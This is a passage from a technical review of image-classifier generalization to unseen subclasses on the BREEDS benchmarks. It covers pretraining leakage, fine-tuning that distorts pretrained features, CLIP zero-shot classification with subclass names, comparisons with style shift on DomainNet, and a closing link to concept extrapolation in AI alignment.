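Every network compared in the previous section started from random weights and trained only on the images of one BREEDS task. Most developers instead start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a much larger collection, very often ImageNet. Every BREEDS subclass is an ImageNet class, so an encoder pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on about 1,300 photographs of gorillas before training on the task's labeled gibbons begins. An encoder pretrained on web images has almost certainly trained on photographs of gorillas too, many of them with "gorilla" in the caption.

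### What "unseen" still means

A target accuracy on BREEDS means different things depending on what the encoder met in pretraining:

| What the encoder has met | Example | What target accuracy then measures |
|---|---|---|
| No gorillas | Training from random weights on source images | Whether a notion of "ape" learned from gibbons and orangutans covers gorillas |
| Gorillas without labels | Contrastive pretraining on ImageNet | Whether the label "ape" carries over to gorillas, in features that gorillas helped to shape |
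| Gorillas with captions | CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match web images with their captions | Whether the model can use what captions told it about gorillas |
| Gorillas labeled "gorilla" | An encoder trained to predict ImageNet's thousand classes | Whether gorillas, which the encoder can already recognize, lie on the same side of the boundary as other apes |

Santurkar and colleagues asked how well models generalize to subclasses they have not seen, which can be tested only by training from random weights on source images. Recent results from such training include the 2026 measurements by Su and colleagues and the diffusion models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

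Unsupervised domain adaptation allows pretraining on unlabeled images of the target subclasses. Captioned images are harder to judge because a caption can contain the label. For example, "a gorilla, the largest of the apes" names both the subclass and the superclass. Outsiders cannot count such captions because developers tend not to disclose all their training data, as *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) points out.

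Pretraining with subclass labels weakens the test of unseen subclasses the most. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS hierarchy with three networks that had all been trained on ImageNet's labels. This doesn't invalidate its results, because it studies changes in how common each group of classes is, while the classes stay the same. But a paper described as following the BREEDS method may not have tested unseen subclasses.

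A web collection can also contain the test photographs themselves. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* measured the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on ImageNet's validation images, which are also the test images for BREEDS. For what the paper calls "soft leakage", accuracy was 14.1 points higher on the leaked images than on the others. Memorization may not explain all of that difference, since widely circulated photographs may also be easier to recognize.

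### Pretraining on all of ImageNet

Shen and colleagues tested what happens when the unlabeled collection grows from one task's images to all of ImageNet. They pretrained SwAV on the full collection and then used the source labels as before. They also tried the published weights of two other methods that learn without labels. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of an image. Barlow Twins makes the features of two altered copies agree while keeping different features uncorrelated. The target accuracies in percent were:

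| Method | Pretraining images | Epochs of pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | the task's source and target | 400 | 75.12 | 62.03 |
| SwAV | all of ImageNet | 400 | 82.00 | 65.90 |
| DINO | all of ImageNet | 800 | 83.05 | 64.50 |
| Barlow Twins | all of ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.11 | 64.48 |

The methods in the last three rows were trained for different numbers of epochs, so these rows don't show which method is best. On Living-17, accuracy rises with the number of epochs, but on Entity-30 the shortest run has the highest accuracy.

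The two SwAV rows are easier to compare because both encoders were pretrained on unlabeled images of every target subclass. The gains of 6.9 and 3.9 points must therefore come from the other ImageNet classes or from more training. For the same number of epochs, pretraining on ImageNet processes about 15 times as many images as pretraining on Living-17's 68 subclasses, and about four times as many as pretraining on Entity-30's 240.

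Some of the other ImageNet classes are closely related to the ones in the test. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) lists seventeen ImageNet classes under "snake" and eleven under "lizard", and Living-17 uses four of each. Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive pretraining works through links between similar images. If so, the other thirteen kinds of snake could connect source snakes to target snakes that have no direct link, though Shen and colleagues did not test this.

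Barlow Twins comes within a point of the 86.0% that Santurkar and colleagues reached on Living-17 by retraining the last layer of a standard network with target labels. On Entity-30, the best of the four encoders falls almost 12 points short of the corresponding 77.6%. Entity-30 has broader labels, and an encoder that groups images by appearance is unlikely to put a buckeye near a strawberry, though both are labeled "fruit".

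### Keeping the target subclasses out

Pretraining one encoder on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the target subclasses could measure how much exposure to those subclasses helps. For Living-17, this would remove 34 of the 1,000 classes, or 3.4% of the images, so the two encoders would have nearly the same amount of training data. None of the BREEDS studies discussed here made this comparison. When Shen and colleagues pretrained on source images only, they excluded the target subclasses but also the rest of ImageNet.

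*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested the effect of such pretraining on Office31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object. Its method has to recognize labeled classes in a new domain and discover unlabeled ones. The paper compared a ResNet-50 trained with labels on all of ImageNet to another trained on ImageNet without the classes that match the unlabeled Office31 classes. For "desk chair", for example, it removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. The second encoder scored 79.6% on the labeled classes and 55.8% on the unlabeled ones, which the paper describes as only marginally different from the first. It adds that the second encoder also trained on fewer images, so even the small difference may not come from exposure to the unlabeled classes.

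This result suggests that an encoder trained on hundreds of other classes has useful features for a class absent from its training data. It is compatible with Shen and colleagues' smaller-scale finding that pretraining on target images beat pretraining on source images by about eight points. The choice of subclasses matters a great deal when there are only 34 to learn from, but the missing ones may matter much less when there are nearly a thousand. The result may not carry over to BREEDS, though, because in Office31 new classes must be found as separate groups, whereas in BREEDS they must be placed under an existing label.

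*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) found that pretrained classifiers of household and medical waste performed almost as well on new objects as on a random split of the images. To test new objects, it kept all photographs of the same object on one side of the split. It measured performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over classes. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet scored 100% on the random split and between 97.9% and 98.8% on new objects, while a small network trained from scratch fell from 96.9% to 81.4%. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of network also differ in design. The pretrained networks had probably been trained on images of similar bottles and boxes in ImageNet, and a new object of a familiar kind is a milder change than a new subclass.

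### How fine-tuning can undo pretraining

A pretrained encoder needs a new last layer for the superclasses. A developer can freeze the encoder and train only that layer, or *fine-tune* the whole network on the source labels. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on data like the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can do worse than training only the last layer when the test data are very different from the training data.

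A constructed example shows the mechanism. Each image consists of two numbers. The first measures a trait that only the source apes have, and the second a trait that only the target apes have. Pretraining on both kinds of ape has produced a good encoder, which adds the two numbers with a weight of 1 each, so every ape gets the feature value 1. The last layer multiplies this feature by *v* to give a score, which should be 1 for an ape. A negative score means "not an ape". The only training example is a source ape, (1, 0).

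With the encoder frozen, training sets *v* to 1, and a target ape, (0, 1), also scores 1. When the whole network trains, the encoder's weight on the second trait never changes, because that trait is 0 in the source and its gradient is therefore always 0. The weight *u* on the first trait changes together with *v* until their product is 1. With very small training steps, $u^2-v^2$ stays constant along the way, which determines where they end up:

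| Training | Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final *u* | Source score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole network | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Whole network | −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four fit the source perfectly. In the third row, the last layer started with the wrong sign, and training flipped the encoder's response to source apes because that was easier than flipping *v*. The target apes kept their old feature value, so the network misclassifies them.

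Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with a linear encoder and a linear last layer. If $L_T$ is the mean squared error on the target, then at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_T}\ \ge\ \sqrt{s}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here φ measures how wrong the starting last layer is, ε is the error of the pretrained features, *k* is the number of features, and *w* is the true weight vector on the inputs. The angle θ describes the overlap between the encoder's directions and those missing from the source data, and *s* is larger when the target data extend in every direction. The bound is positive when the features are good and the last layer starts out badly wrong, as a random one usually does. It holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the error. In a second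 theorem, the target error of training only the last layer becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning as ε approaches zero.

The remedy is to train the last layer first, with the encoder frozen. This makes φ small when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning should change the features little. Practitioners had already used this two-step method, but not to improve accuracy on shifted data.

For BREEDS, Kumar and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. They then trained on source labels for 20 epochs, and chose the learning rate and stopping time by source accuracy. On Living-17 they also tried two CLIP encoders. Each cell gives source and target accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

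| Task and encoder | Whole network | Last layer only | Last layer first, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Living-17, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Living-17, CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 / 67.3 | 94.7 / 78.6 | 95.6 / 77.0 |
| Living-17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.8 / 81.5 | 97.5 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 86.1 |

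Fine-tuning the whole network gives the lowest target accuracy in every row, by up to 11 points. This gap does not show up in source accuracy. With the CLIP ResNet-50, fine-tuning and training only the last layer both reach 94.7% on the source. The two-step recipe recovers most of the loss, but on BREEDS its target accuracy is not clearly better than a frozen encoder's. It does raise source accuracy, by 3.1 points on Entity-30.

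Which recipe works better also depends on the size of the shift. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets whose makers tried to reproduce the original data, fine-tuning the whole network beat training only the last layer.

On Entity-30, a frozen encoder with a new last layer has much lower target accuracy when source accuracy is used to set the strength of the layer's penalty on large weights. When Kumar and colleagues set it by target accuracy instead, that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.2%. Fine-tuning also improved with selection on the target, but only to 64.1%. HaoChen and colleagues had already found that the last layer matters, gaining 17 to 19 points by replacing it alone.

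Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning. In the linear theory, fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions that the source data lack, so target features should move less than source features. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Target features did move less, but they still moved 89% as far as source features, so most of the movement is not the one-sided kind that the theory describes. The results fit the theory's other prediction much better, since the features moved less than a tenth as far when the last layer was already in place.

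Pretraining on unlabeled images of every target subclass does not eliminate the drop from source to target. The frozen MoCo-v2 encoder, which was pretrained this way, still loses 14 points on Living-17 and 27 on Entity-30. On Living-17, its ResNet-50 features gave 82.2%, against 78.6% for frozen features from CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained with captions rather than on ImageNet images without text.

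### Asking for the subclass by name

CLIP can also classify images without any labeled training images, which is called *zero-shot classification*. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To classify an image, it turns each possible label into a phrase such as "a photo of an ape" and chooses the label whose phrase has the vector most similar to the image's.

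Novack and colleagues observed that broad labels make poor captions. Their method asks for narrower names instead:

1. List the subclasses of each superclass, such as "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" for "ape".
2. Compute CLIP's probability for every subclass *s*, with the subclasses of all the superclasses competing against one another.
3. Multiply each one by CLIP's probability for its superclass, and choose the subclass with the largest product.
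4. Answer with the superclass to which that subclass belongs.

In symbols, the answer for an image *x* is the superclass of

$$\arg\max_s\ p_{\text{sub}}(s\mid x)\;p_{\text{super}}(\text{parent}(s)\mid x).$$

Suppose that, with superclass names as the labels, CLIP gives a gorilla photograph a 45% probability of "bear" and 40% of "ape". With subclass names, it gives "gorilla" 70% and "brown bear" 10%. Multiplying each superclass probability by its subclass probability gives 0.28 for "ape" and 0.045 for "bear", so the prediction is "ape".

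Novack and colleagues tested this on all four BREEDS tasks with a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. They used three kinds of list: the subclasses actually in the task, all the ImageNet classes below each superclass, and ten subclasses that the language model GPT-3 named when given only the superclass. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Superclass names only | Subclasses in the task | All ImageNet subclasses | GPT-3's subclasses |
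|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 92.6 | 90.7 | 78.1 |
| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 71.7 |
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 79.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 81.7 |

Each figure is an average over eight versions of the images, including sketches, ImageNetV2 and five kinds of corruption, so it isn't comparable with the target accuracies of the other methods.

The method scores high without extending a concept to new members. In the original BREEDS problem, the learner has to work out from gibbons and orangutans that gorillas are apes. Here that fact comes from what Novack and colleagues describe as a table lookup from subclass to superclass. CLIP only has to recognize a gorilla, which it learned to do from captions. Because the method uses no labeled source images, CLIP handles source and target subclasses in the same way.

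The table also gives CLIP the benchmark's odd groupings. If CLIP recognizes a knee pad in Entity-30, the answer is "footwear", because the benchmark puts knee pads there. With superclass names alone, CLIP would have to match the image to "footwear" directly. This probably accounts for some of the 18.5-point gain on Entity-30. Living-17 has more sensible groups and gains only 2.7 points. It also had less room to improve, but the true list still removes a smaller share of its errors, 30% compared with 62% on Entity-30.

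True subclass lists help most when the labels are broad. When Novack and colleagues cut the ImageNet hierarchy at different depths, using the lists raised accuracy from 67.4% to 97.1% at the top level, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% at the sixth, where nearly every label is already an ImageNet class.

GPT-3's lists add only 0.5 to 1.9 points. They often miss the right names, and some contain no real subclasses, like "red, yellow, green" for apples. Novack and colleagues added the superclass itself to each list to reduce the harm from bad lists. Extra names do little harm, since using all the ImageNet subclasses scores at most 2.2 points below using the exact list. A list that names gibbons and orangutans but omits gorillas would be the closest zero-shot equivalent of an unseen subclass. CLIP would then classify a gorilla by whether its image matched "orangutan" or "black bear" more closely.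 Novack and colleagues did not remove names deliberately, so their results don't show how often CLIP would classify such images correctly.

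## Unseen subclasses compared with changes of style

In *style shift*, source and target depict the same classes differently, whereas in unseen-subclass shift the target contains subclasses that are absent from the labeled source data. For example, a Living-17 classifier is trained on labeled photographs of orangutans but not of gorillas. A sketch of an orangutan is a case of style shift, because it keeps the animal's outline and face but loses its color and fur. A photograph of a gorilla is a case of unseen-subclass shift. It looks like the training pictures, but to classify it correctly the classifier must extend the concept of an ape to a kind of ape for which it had no labeled examples.

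The two cases also differ in what makes an answer correct. The sketch gets its label from the orangutan it depicts. The gorilla's label comes from a classification of animals that people made. It doesn't follow from the labels of gibbons and orangutans, so the learner has to guess where the classification puts gorillas.

In both cases, adaptation methods also train on target images without labels, so "unseen" here means only unlabeled.

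### The same methods on DomainNet

Shen and colleagues ran standard training, DANN, SENTRY and SwAV on DomainNet as well as on BREEDS, which allows a comparison within one study. They used 40 of DomainNet's 345 classes and four styles: photographs, paintings, sketches and clipart. Each style served as the source for each of the others, which makes 12 pairs. The networks again started from random weights. The target accuracies in percent, averaged over the 12 pairs, were:

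| Method | Usual augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.67 | 37.68 |
| DANN | 38.38 | 45.81 |
| SENTRY | 31.58 | 25.82 |
| SwAV pretraining | – | 44.91 |

DANN, which trailed both SwAV and SENTRY on the BREEDS tasks, has the highest accuracy here. Its lead over SwAV is less than a point and disappears when both methods train for the same number of epochs (45.00% against 44.91%). But compared with the other methods, alignment clearly does better than it did on unseen subclasses when the change is one of style, where one adjustment to the features, such as ignoring color, can help every class.

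Strong augmentation alone adds 11 points to standard training on DomainNet, compared with three on Living-17 and none on Entity-30. The augmentation distorts or removes color, which is a mild change of style. Training on gray and recolored photographs therefore prepares a network somewhat for sketches, but recoloring photographs of gibbons doesn't prepare it to recognize gorillas.

The averages don't show that the better method depends on the direction of adaptation. SwAV beats DANN with strong augmentation by 7 to 19 points when the target consists of photographs, but DANN wins all six comparisons, by 5 to 14 points, when the target consists of sketches or clipart. This may be because sketches and clipart leave out detail, so matching their features mostly means ignoring detail in the source. BREEDS splits subclasses between source and target at random, so it has no comparable direction.

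### Why SENTRY fails on some changes of style

SENTRY raised accuracy on both BREEDS tasks, but on DomainNet with strong augmentation it was 12 points less accurate than standard training. The results for individual pairs show where this comes from. The table uses the usual augmentation and orders the pairs by the accuracy of the standard network SENTRY started from.

| Source and target | Standard training | SENTRY, last epoch | SENTRY, stopped on source accuracy |
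|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clipart | 45.92 | 65.41 | 63.49 |
| Photographs to paintings | 43.25 | 57.03 | 55.00 |
| Sketches to clipart | 34.41 | 53.03 | 51.67 |
| Paintings to photographs | 33.86 | 42.98 | 41.83 |
| Photographs to sketches | 29.55 | 42.89 | 43.27 |
| Sketches to photographs | 28.09 | 55.81 | 54.96 |
| Paintings to clipart | 22.83 | 2.10 | 25.43 |
| Clipart to photographs | 20.68 | 8.84 | 21.23 |
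| Sketches to paintings | 20.66 | 42.97 | 42.87 |
| Paintings to sketches | 16.63 | 1.92 | 20.22 |
| Clipart to sketches | 12.59 | 4.42 | 10.38 |
| Clipart to paintings | 11.52 | 1.58 | 10.42 |

SENTRY gained 9 to 28 points on every pair where the starting network was more than 28% accurate. Accuracy collapsed on five of the six pairs with a weaker start, and on three of those it fell below the 2.5% expected from guessing. This supports Shen and colleagues' view that SENTRY needs a fairly accurate starting network. On Living-17 and Entity-30, the starting networks were 60% and 53% accurate.

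Initialization also differs between the studies. SENTRY's developers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and their method was among the best on DomainNet. Shen and colleagues left out that pretraining so that every method would use the same data.

Low starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though. From paintings to photographs, SENTRY with strong augmentation fell to 3.51%, while standard training reached 33.86% with the usual augmentation and 45.59% with the strong one. From sketches to paintings, SENTRY doubled a low starting accuracy of 20.66%. Class proportions may also play a part. In DomainNet they are very uneven and differ between styles, whereas in BREEDS they are nearly the same in source and target. A method that trains on its own predictions can amplify a bias toward common classes. Shen and colleagues did not separate this cause from the others.

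Stopping training based on source accuracy prevents most of the damage. It raises SENTRY's average with the usual augmentation from 31.58% to 36.73%, ten points above standard training with the same augmentation. Self-training can therefore work when the style changes, but less reliably than on BREEDS.

### Is a new subclass closer to its class than a new style?

The classifiers that Shen and colleagues trained to tell augmented images of two groups apart allow a comparison of the two shifts, since a higher error suggests that the groups overlap more. The errors in percent were:

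| The two groups differ in | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 36.58 | 27.36 |
| Class only | 21.43 | 32.88 |
| Both | 19.55 | 25.12 |

On Living-17, the classifiers confused source apes with target apes, for example, nearly twice as often as with target bears (36.58% against 19.55%). On DomainNet, they confused photographs of clocks with sketches of clocks only slightly more often than with sketches of butterflies (27.36% against 25.12%). By this measure, images of a new subclass are closer to their class than images in a new style are. Even for the closest two styles, photographs and paintings, the ratio of the two errors is only 1.20, compared with 1.87 on Living-17.

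Each classifier was trained from scratch on images from only two groups, so Shen and colleagues warn that the errors may be too high and that only their relative sizes are meaningful. The number of images per group also differs between the datasets, and classifiers trained on fewer images make more mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a better classifier, on the same DomainNet comparisons. Its error in telling images apart was 4.58% when only the style changed, 1.44% when only the class changed and 0.54% when both changed. By these figures, CLIP is more than eight times as likely to confuse a sketch of a clock with a photograph of a clock as with a photograph of a butterfly. Styles had been easier to tell apart than classes for the networks trained from scratch, but classes were easier for CLIP. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because captions on the web describe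 what a picture shows more often than how it was made. They report no CLIP figures for Living-17, so this study doesn't show whether the new apes would still be closer to the old ones than sketches are to photographs.

The formula that Shen and colleagues fitted to SwAV's gains on DomainNet doesn't apply to Living-17 either. It would predict a gain roughly 2,000 times as large with the Living-17 ratios as with the average DomainNet ratios.

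SwAV's features support the original measurement. The average cosine between the source and target directions for the same class was 0.397 on Living-17 but only 0.187 on DomainNet, where it ranged from 0.138 to 0.228 for individual pairs of styles. The features on DomainNet also separate styles about as well as classes, with errors of 7.54% and 7.03% respectively. On Living-17, telling source apes from target apes produces six times as many errors as telling apes from other animals. For a network with no outside pretraining, then, moving to unseen subclasses does seem to be a smaller shift than changing style.

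### Which layers need to change

Lee and others asked which part of a network is worth retraining after a shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on source data and then on a small set of labeled target images, changing one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest. For the BREEDS tasks they used 50 labeled target images per superclass. Their comparison includes corrupted images, which resemble a change of style in that the objects stay the same, and CIFAR-Flip, where the images stay the same but every label changes to a different one. The target accuracies in percent were:

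| Test | What changes | No retraining | Whole network | Best single block | Position of that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | noise, blur and similar effects | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur and similar effects | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | first |
| Living-17 | subclasses | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Entity-30 | subclasses | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | labels | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | last |

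On Living-17, the best block's lead over the whole network is smaller than the standard error, so the position of the best block is more informative than the size of its lead. The difference is clearer in a second experiment with a CLIP transformer, where retraining the third of four groups of layers raised Living-17 accuracy from 65.6% to 86.1%. Retraining the first group gave 75.3%, the whole network 77.3%, and the last layers 72.6%.

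Lee and colleagues explain the two ends of this pattern with a network of two layers, $f(x)=v\cdot\phi(Bx)$, where *B* is the first layer, *v* is the last and φ is a fixed function. Suppose that a corruption turns every image *x* into *Ax* for some invertible matrix *A*. Replacing *B* with $BA^{-1}$ then undoes the corruption exactly:

$$v\cdot\phi(BA^{-1}Ax)=v\cdot\phi(Bx).$$

Retraining *v* alone may not be enough, because *B* may discard parts of *Ax* needed for the prediction. If the images stay the same but every output is multiplied by a number *t*, replacing *v* with *tv* is the right change, and changing *B* may not be enough.

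The propositions do not cover new subclasses, so only experiments support the middle-block result. The formula still shows how new subclasses differ from changes of style. A corruption, and to some extent a change of style, alters every image in the same way, so a first layer may be able to undo it. No transformation turns each gibbon photograph into a gorilla photograph, so no first layer can reverse a change of subclass.

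The middle block's success is weaker evidence than it seems about where the network's main fault lies. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added random noise to one part of a trained network and then retrained each part in turn. When they damaged the last layer, retraining the block just before it restored accuracy to 92.0%, and retraining the last layer itself restored it to 91.8%. When they damaged that block instead, retraining the last layer reached only 62.0%. An earlier block can make up for a bad last layer much more easily than the reverse, so a middle block could do best on BREEDS even if the network's main fault were a badly placed boundary.

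The experiment also differs from unlabeled adaptation because Lee and colleagues used target labels for training and for choosing hyperparameters. Their ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, which includes every target subclass, so it probably had useful features for gorillas from the start. They also tested adaptation without labels, but only on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, continuing to update the whole network as test images arrived cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. It is still unknown whether updating only a middle block would help unlabeled adaptation on BREEDS.

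### Missing backgrounds and missing kinds

Yang and colleagues put Living-17 in the same category as ImageNetBG and NICO++, two datasets that don't involve new kinds of object. In all three, the test images contain something absent from training. In Yang and colleagues' version of ImageNetBG, a network trains on ordinary photographs and then classifies objects pasted onto other backgrounds. NICO++ has 60 classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and they removed some combinations of class and context from training.

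Their formula shows why the grouping is uneasy. It splits a prediction for an image with core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes *a* into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

Yang and colleagues assume that core features stay the same between training and test, so they set aside the first factor and treat every shift as a change in the other two. That assumption is in question on Living-17, where they acknowledge that an "attribute" is hard to define.

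They compared 20 algorithms by the accuracy of the worst group, which on Living-17 is the worst superclass. Without information about attributes, the results for some of them were:

| Method | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.8 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| Reweighting the classes | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Standard training, then a class-balanced last layer | 78.2 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
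| The same, with reweighting | 77.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

Reweighting leaves the Living-17 result exactly the same, as expected, since all the classes have the same number of images. The two-stage methods gain three to five points on Living-17. This gain cannot come from correcting an imbalance, but may come from refitting the last layer. Balancing the classifier lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average over the datasets with missing attributes, but raised it by 11.9 points under class imbalance.

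The columns can't be used to rank the shifts by difficulty, because the Living-17 networks started from random weights and the others from ImageNet pretraining, and because the groups are of different kinds. The comparison shows that methods built for rare groups help little with absent ones, whether a background or a type of animal is missing.

### Distance from the known classes

If a new kind of member is harder to recognize the further it lies from the known ones, then unseen subclasses form a scale instead of a single type of shift. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built such a scale from the larger ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. They measured how close each class lies to the standard thousand in WordNet, using the *Lin similarity* between two concepts,

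$$\text{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,I(c_{12})}{I(c_1)+I(c_2)},\qquad I(c)=-\log p(c),$$

where $c_{12}$ is the narrowest category that contains both, and *p(c)* is the share of all concepts that fall under *c*. Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 concepts, of which 10 are apes and 200 are mammals. Two kinds of ape then have a similarity of 0.67, and an ape and some other mammal have 0.23.

For each new class, they found its highest similarity to any of the thousand standard classes. They ranked the new classes by this similarity and formed five levels of a thousand classes each, with level 1 closest to the standard classes and level 5 furthest. All the images come from ImageNet, so style stays roughly constant, as it does in BREEDS. They froze 31 networks and trained a new linear classifier on the labeled images of each level.

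Every network's accuracy fell at each step from level 1 to level 5. Part of the fall may be because the thousand classes at one level can be harder to tell apart than those at another. Comparing networks at the same level avoids this problem. Several networks trained without labels, including DINO and SwAV, beat a ResNet-50 trained with labels at all five levels, and their advantage tended to grow with distance. Training tricks that mix images together with their labels raised accuracy on the standard classes, but the gain disappeared on new ones. Two transformers about the size of a ResNet-50 clearly beat it on the standard classes, but they lost practically all of that lead on new ones and did slightly worse at level 5.

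These results measure only the features, because every new class had its own labeled training images. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested whether an encoder's features can separate gorillas from chimpanzees once both are labeled, whereas BREEDS tests whether a last layer fitted to gibbons also assigns gorillas to the right superclass. In the BREEDS experiments, more distant splits lowered the accuracy of the original last layer but hardly affected that of a retrained one. Both findings can be true, because the BREEDS subclasses always share a superclass, while the most distant ImageNet classes may be unlike anything in training.

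### What new subclasses demand of a network

One view is that new subclasses need different mid-level features, namely detectors for parts and textures that were not needed for the source animals. The middle-block results support this view, as does the fall in accuracy with semantic distance. Pretraining on target images also helps more than pretraining on source images, which is hard to explain if the source images already teach every feature needed for the target.

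Another view is that the network has learned the features it needs but its last layer combines them badly. Santurkar and colleagues recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost on Living-17 by retraining only the last layer of a standard network with target labels. Lee and colleagues gained only 7.0 points from retraining the last layers of CLIP, compared with 20.5 from retraining the best block. Much of this difference may come from the amount of labeled data, since Santurkar and colleagues had about 2,600 labeled images per target superclass and Lee and colleagues had 50. With so few images, adjusting features that are already nearly right may be easier than finding a good boundary among imperfect ones. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which the last layer causes most of the loss on narrow labels such as "ape" and weak features matter more as labels get broader.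 Retraining the last layer recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30, which have broader labels.

The category boundaries in BREEDS are conventional, but they mostly follow visible similarity. Annotators who saw only example images sorted new subclasses almost as well as familiar ones, and models with standard training classify about half of the Entity-30 target images correctly, compared with 3.3% for guessing. Some groupings are arbitrary, such as Entity-30 counting knee pads as footwear because of an editing procedure, which no one could infer from images of clogs and loafers. DomainNet labels don't have this problem, since a sketch of a clock is still a clock. But the odd groupings in BREEDS are too few to explain the drop in accuracy on unseen subclasses.

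In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, Stuart Armstrong has used the term *concept extrapolation* for a broader version of the gorilla problem. It means safely extending a concept or goal from the narrow training situation where it was defined to a more general one. Armstrong argues that training data will always be too narrow, so a trustworthy AI system must be able to do this well.

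BREEDS is relevant to part of that claim because it shows that a network can learn a concept almost perfectly on the subclasses in its training data and still misapply it to closely related ones. Su and colleagues found that networks are more confident in these mistakes than in mistakes on corrupted images when the error rates are equal, which makes these mistakes harder to notice. But people settled the correct label for every BREEDS image in advance, while Armstrong is also concerned with situations so unfamiliar that people might not know how the concept should apply. The adaptation methods that did best on BREEDS also had hundreds of unlabeled pictures of each new kind of animal. A system that meets something new for the first time has no such pictures, so standard training is the closer comparison.
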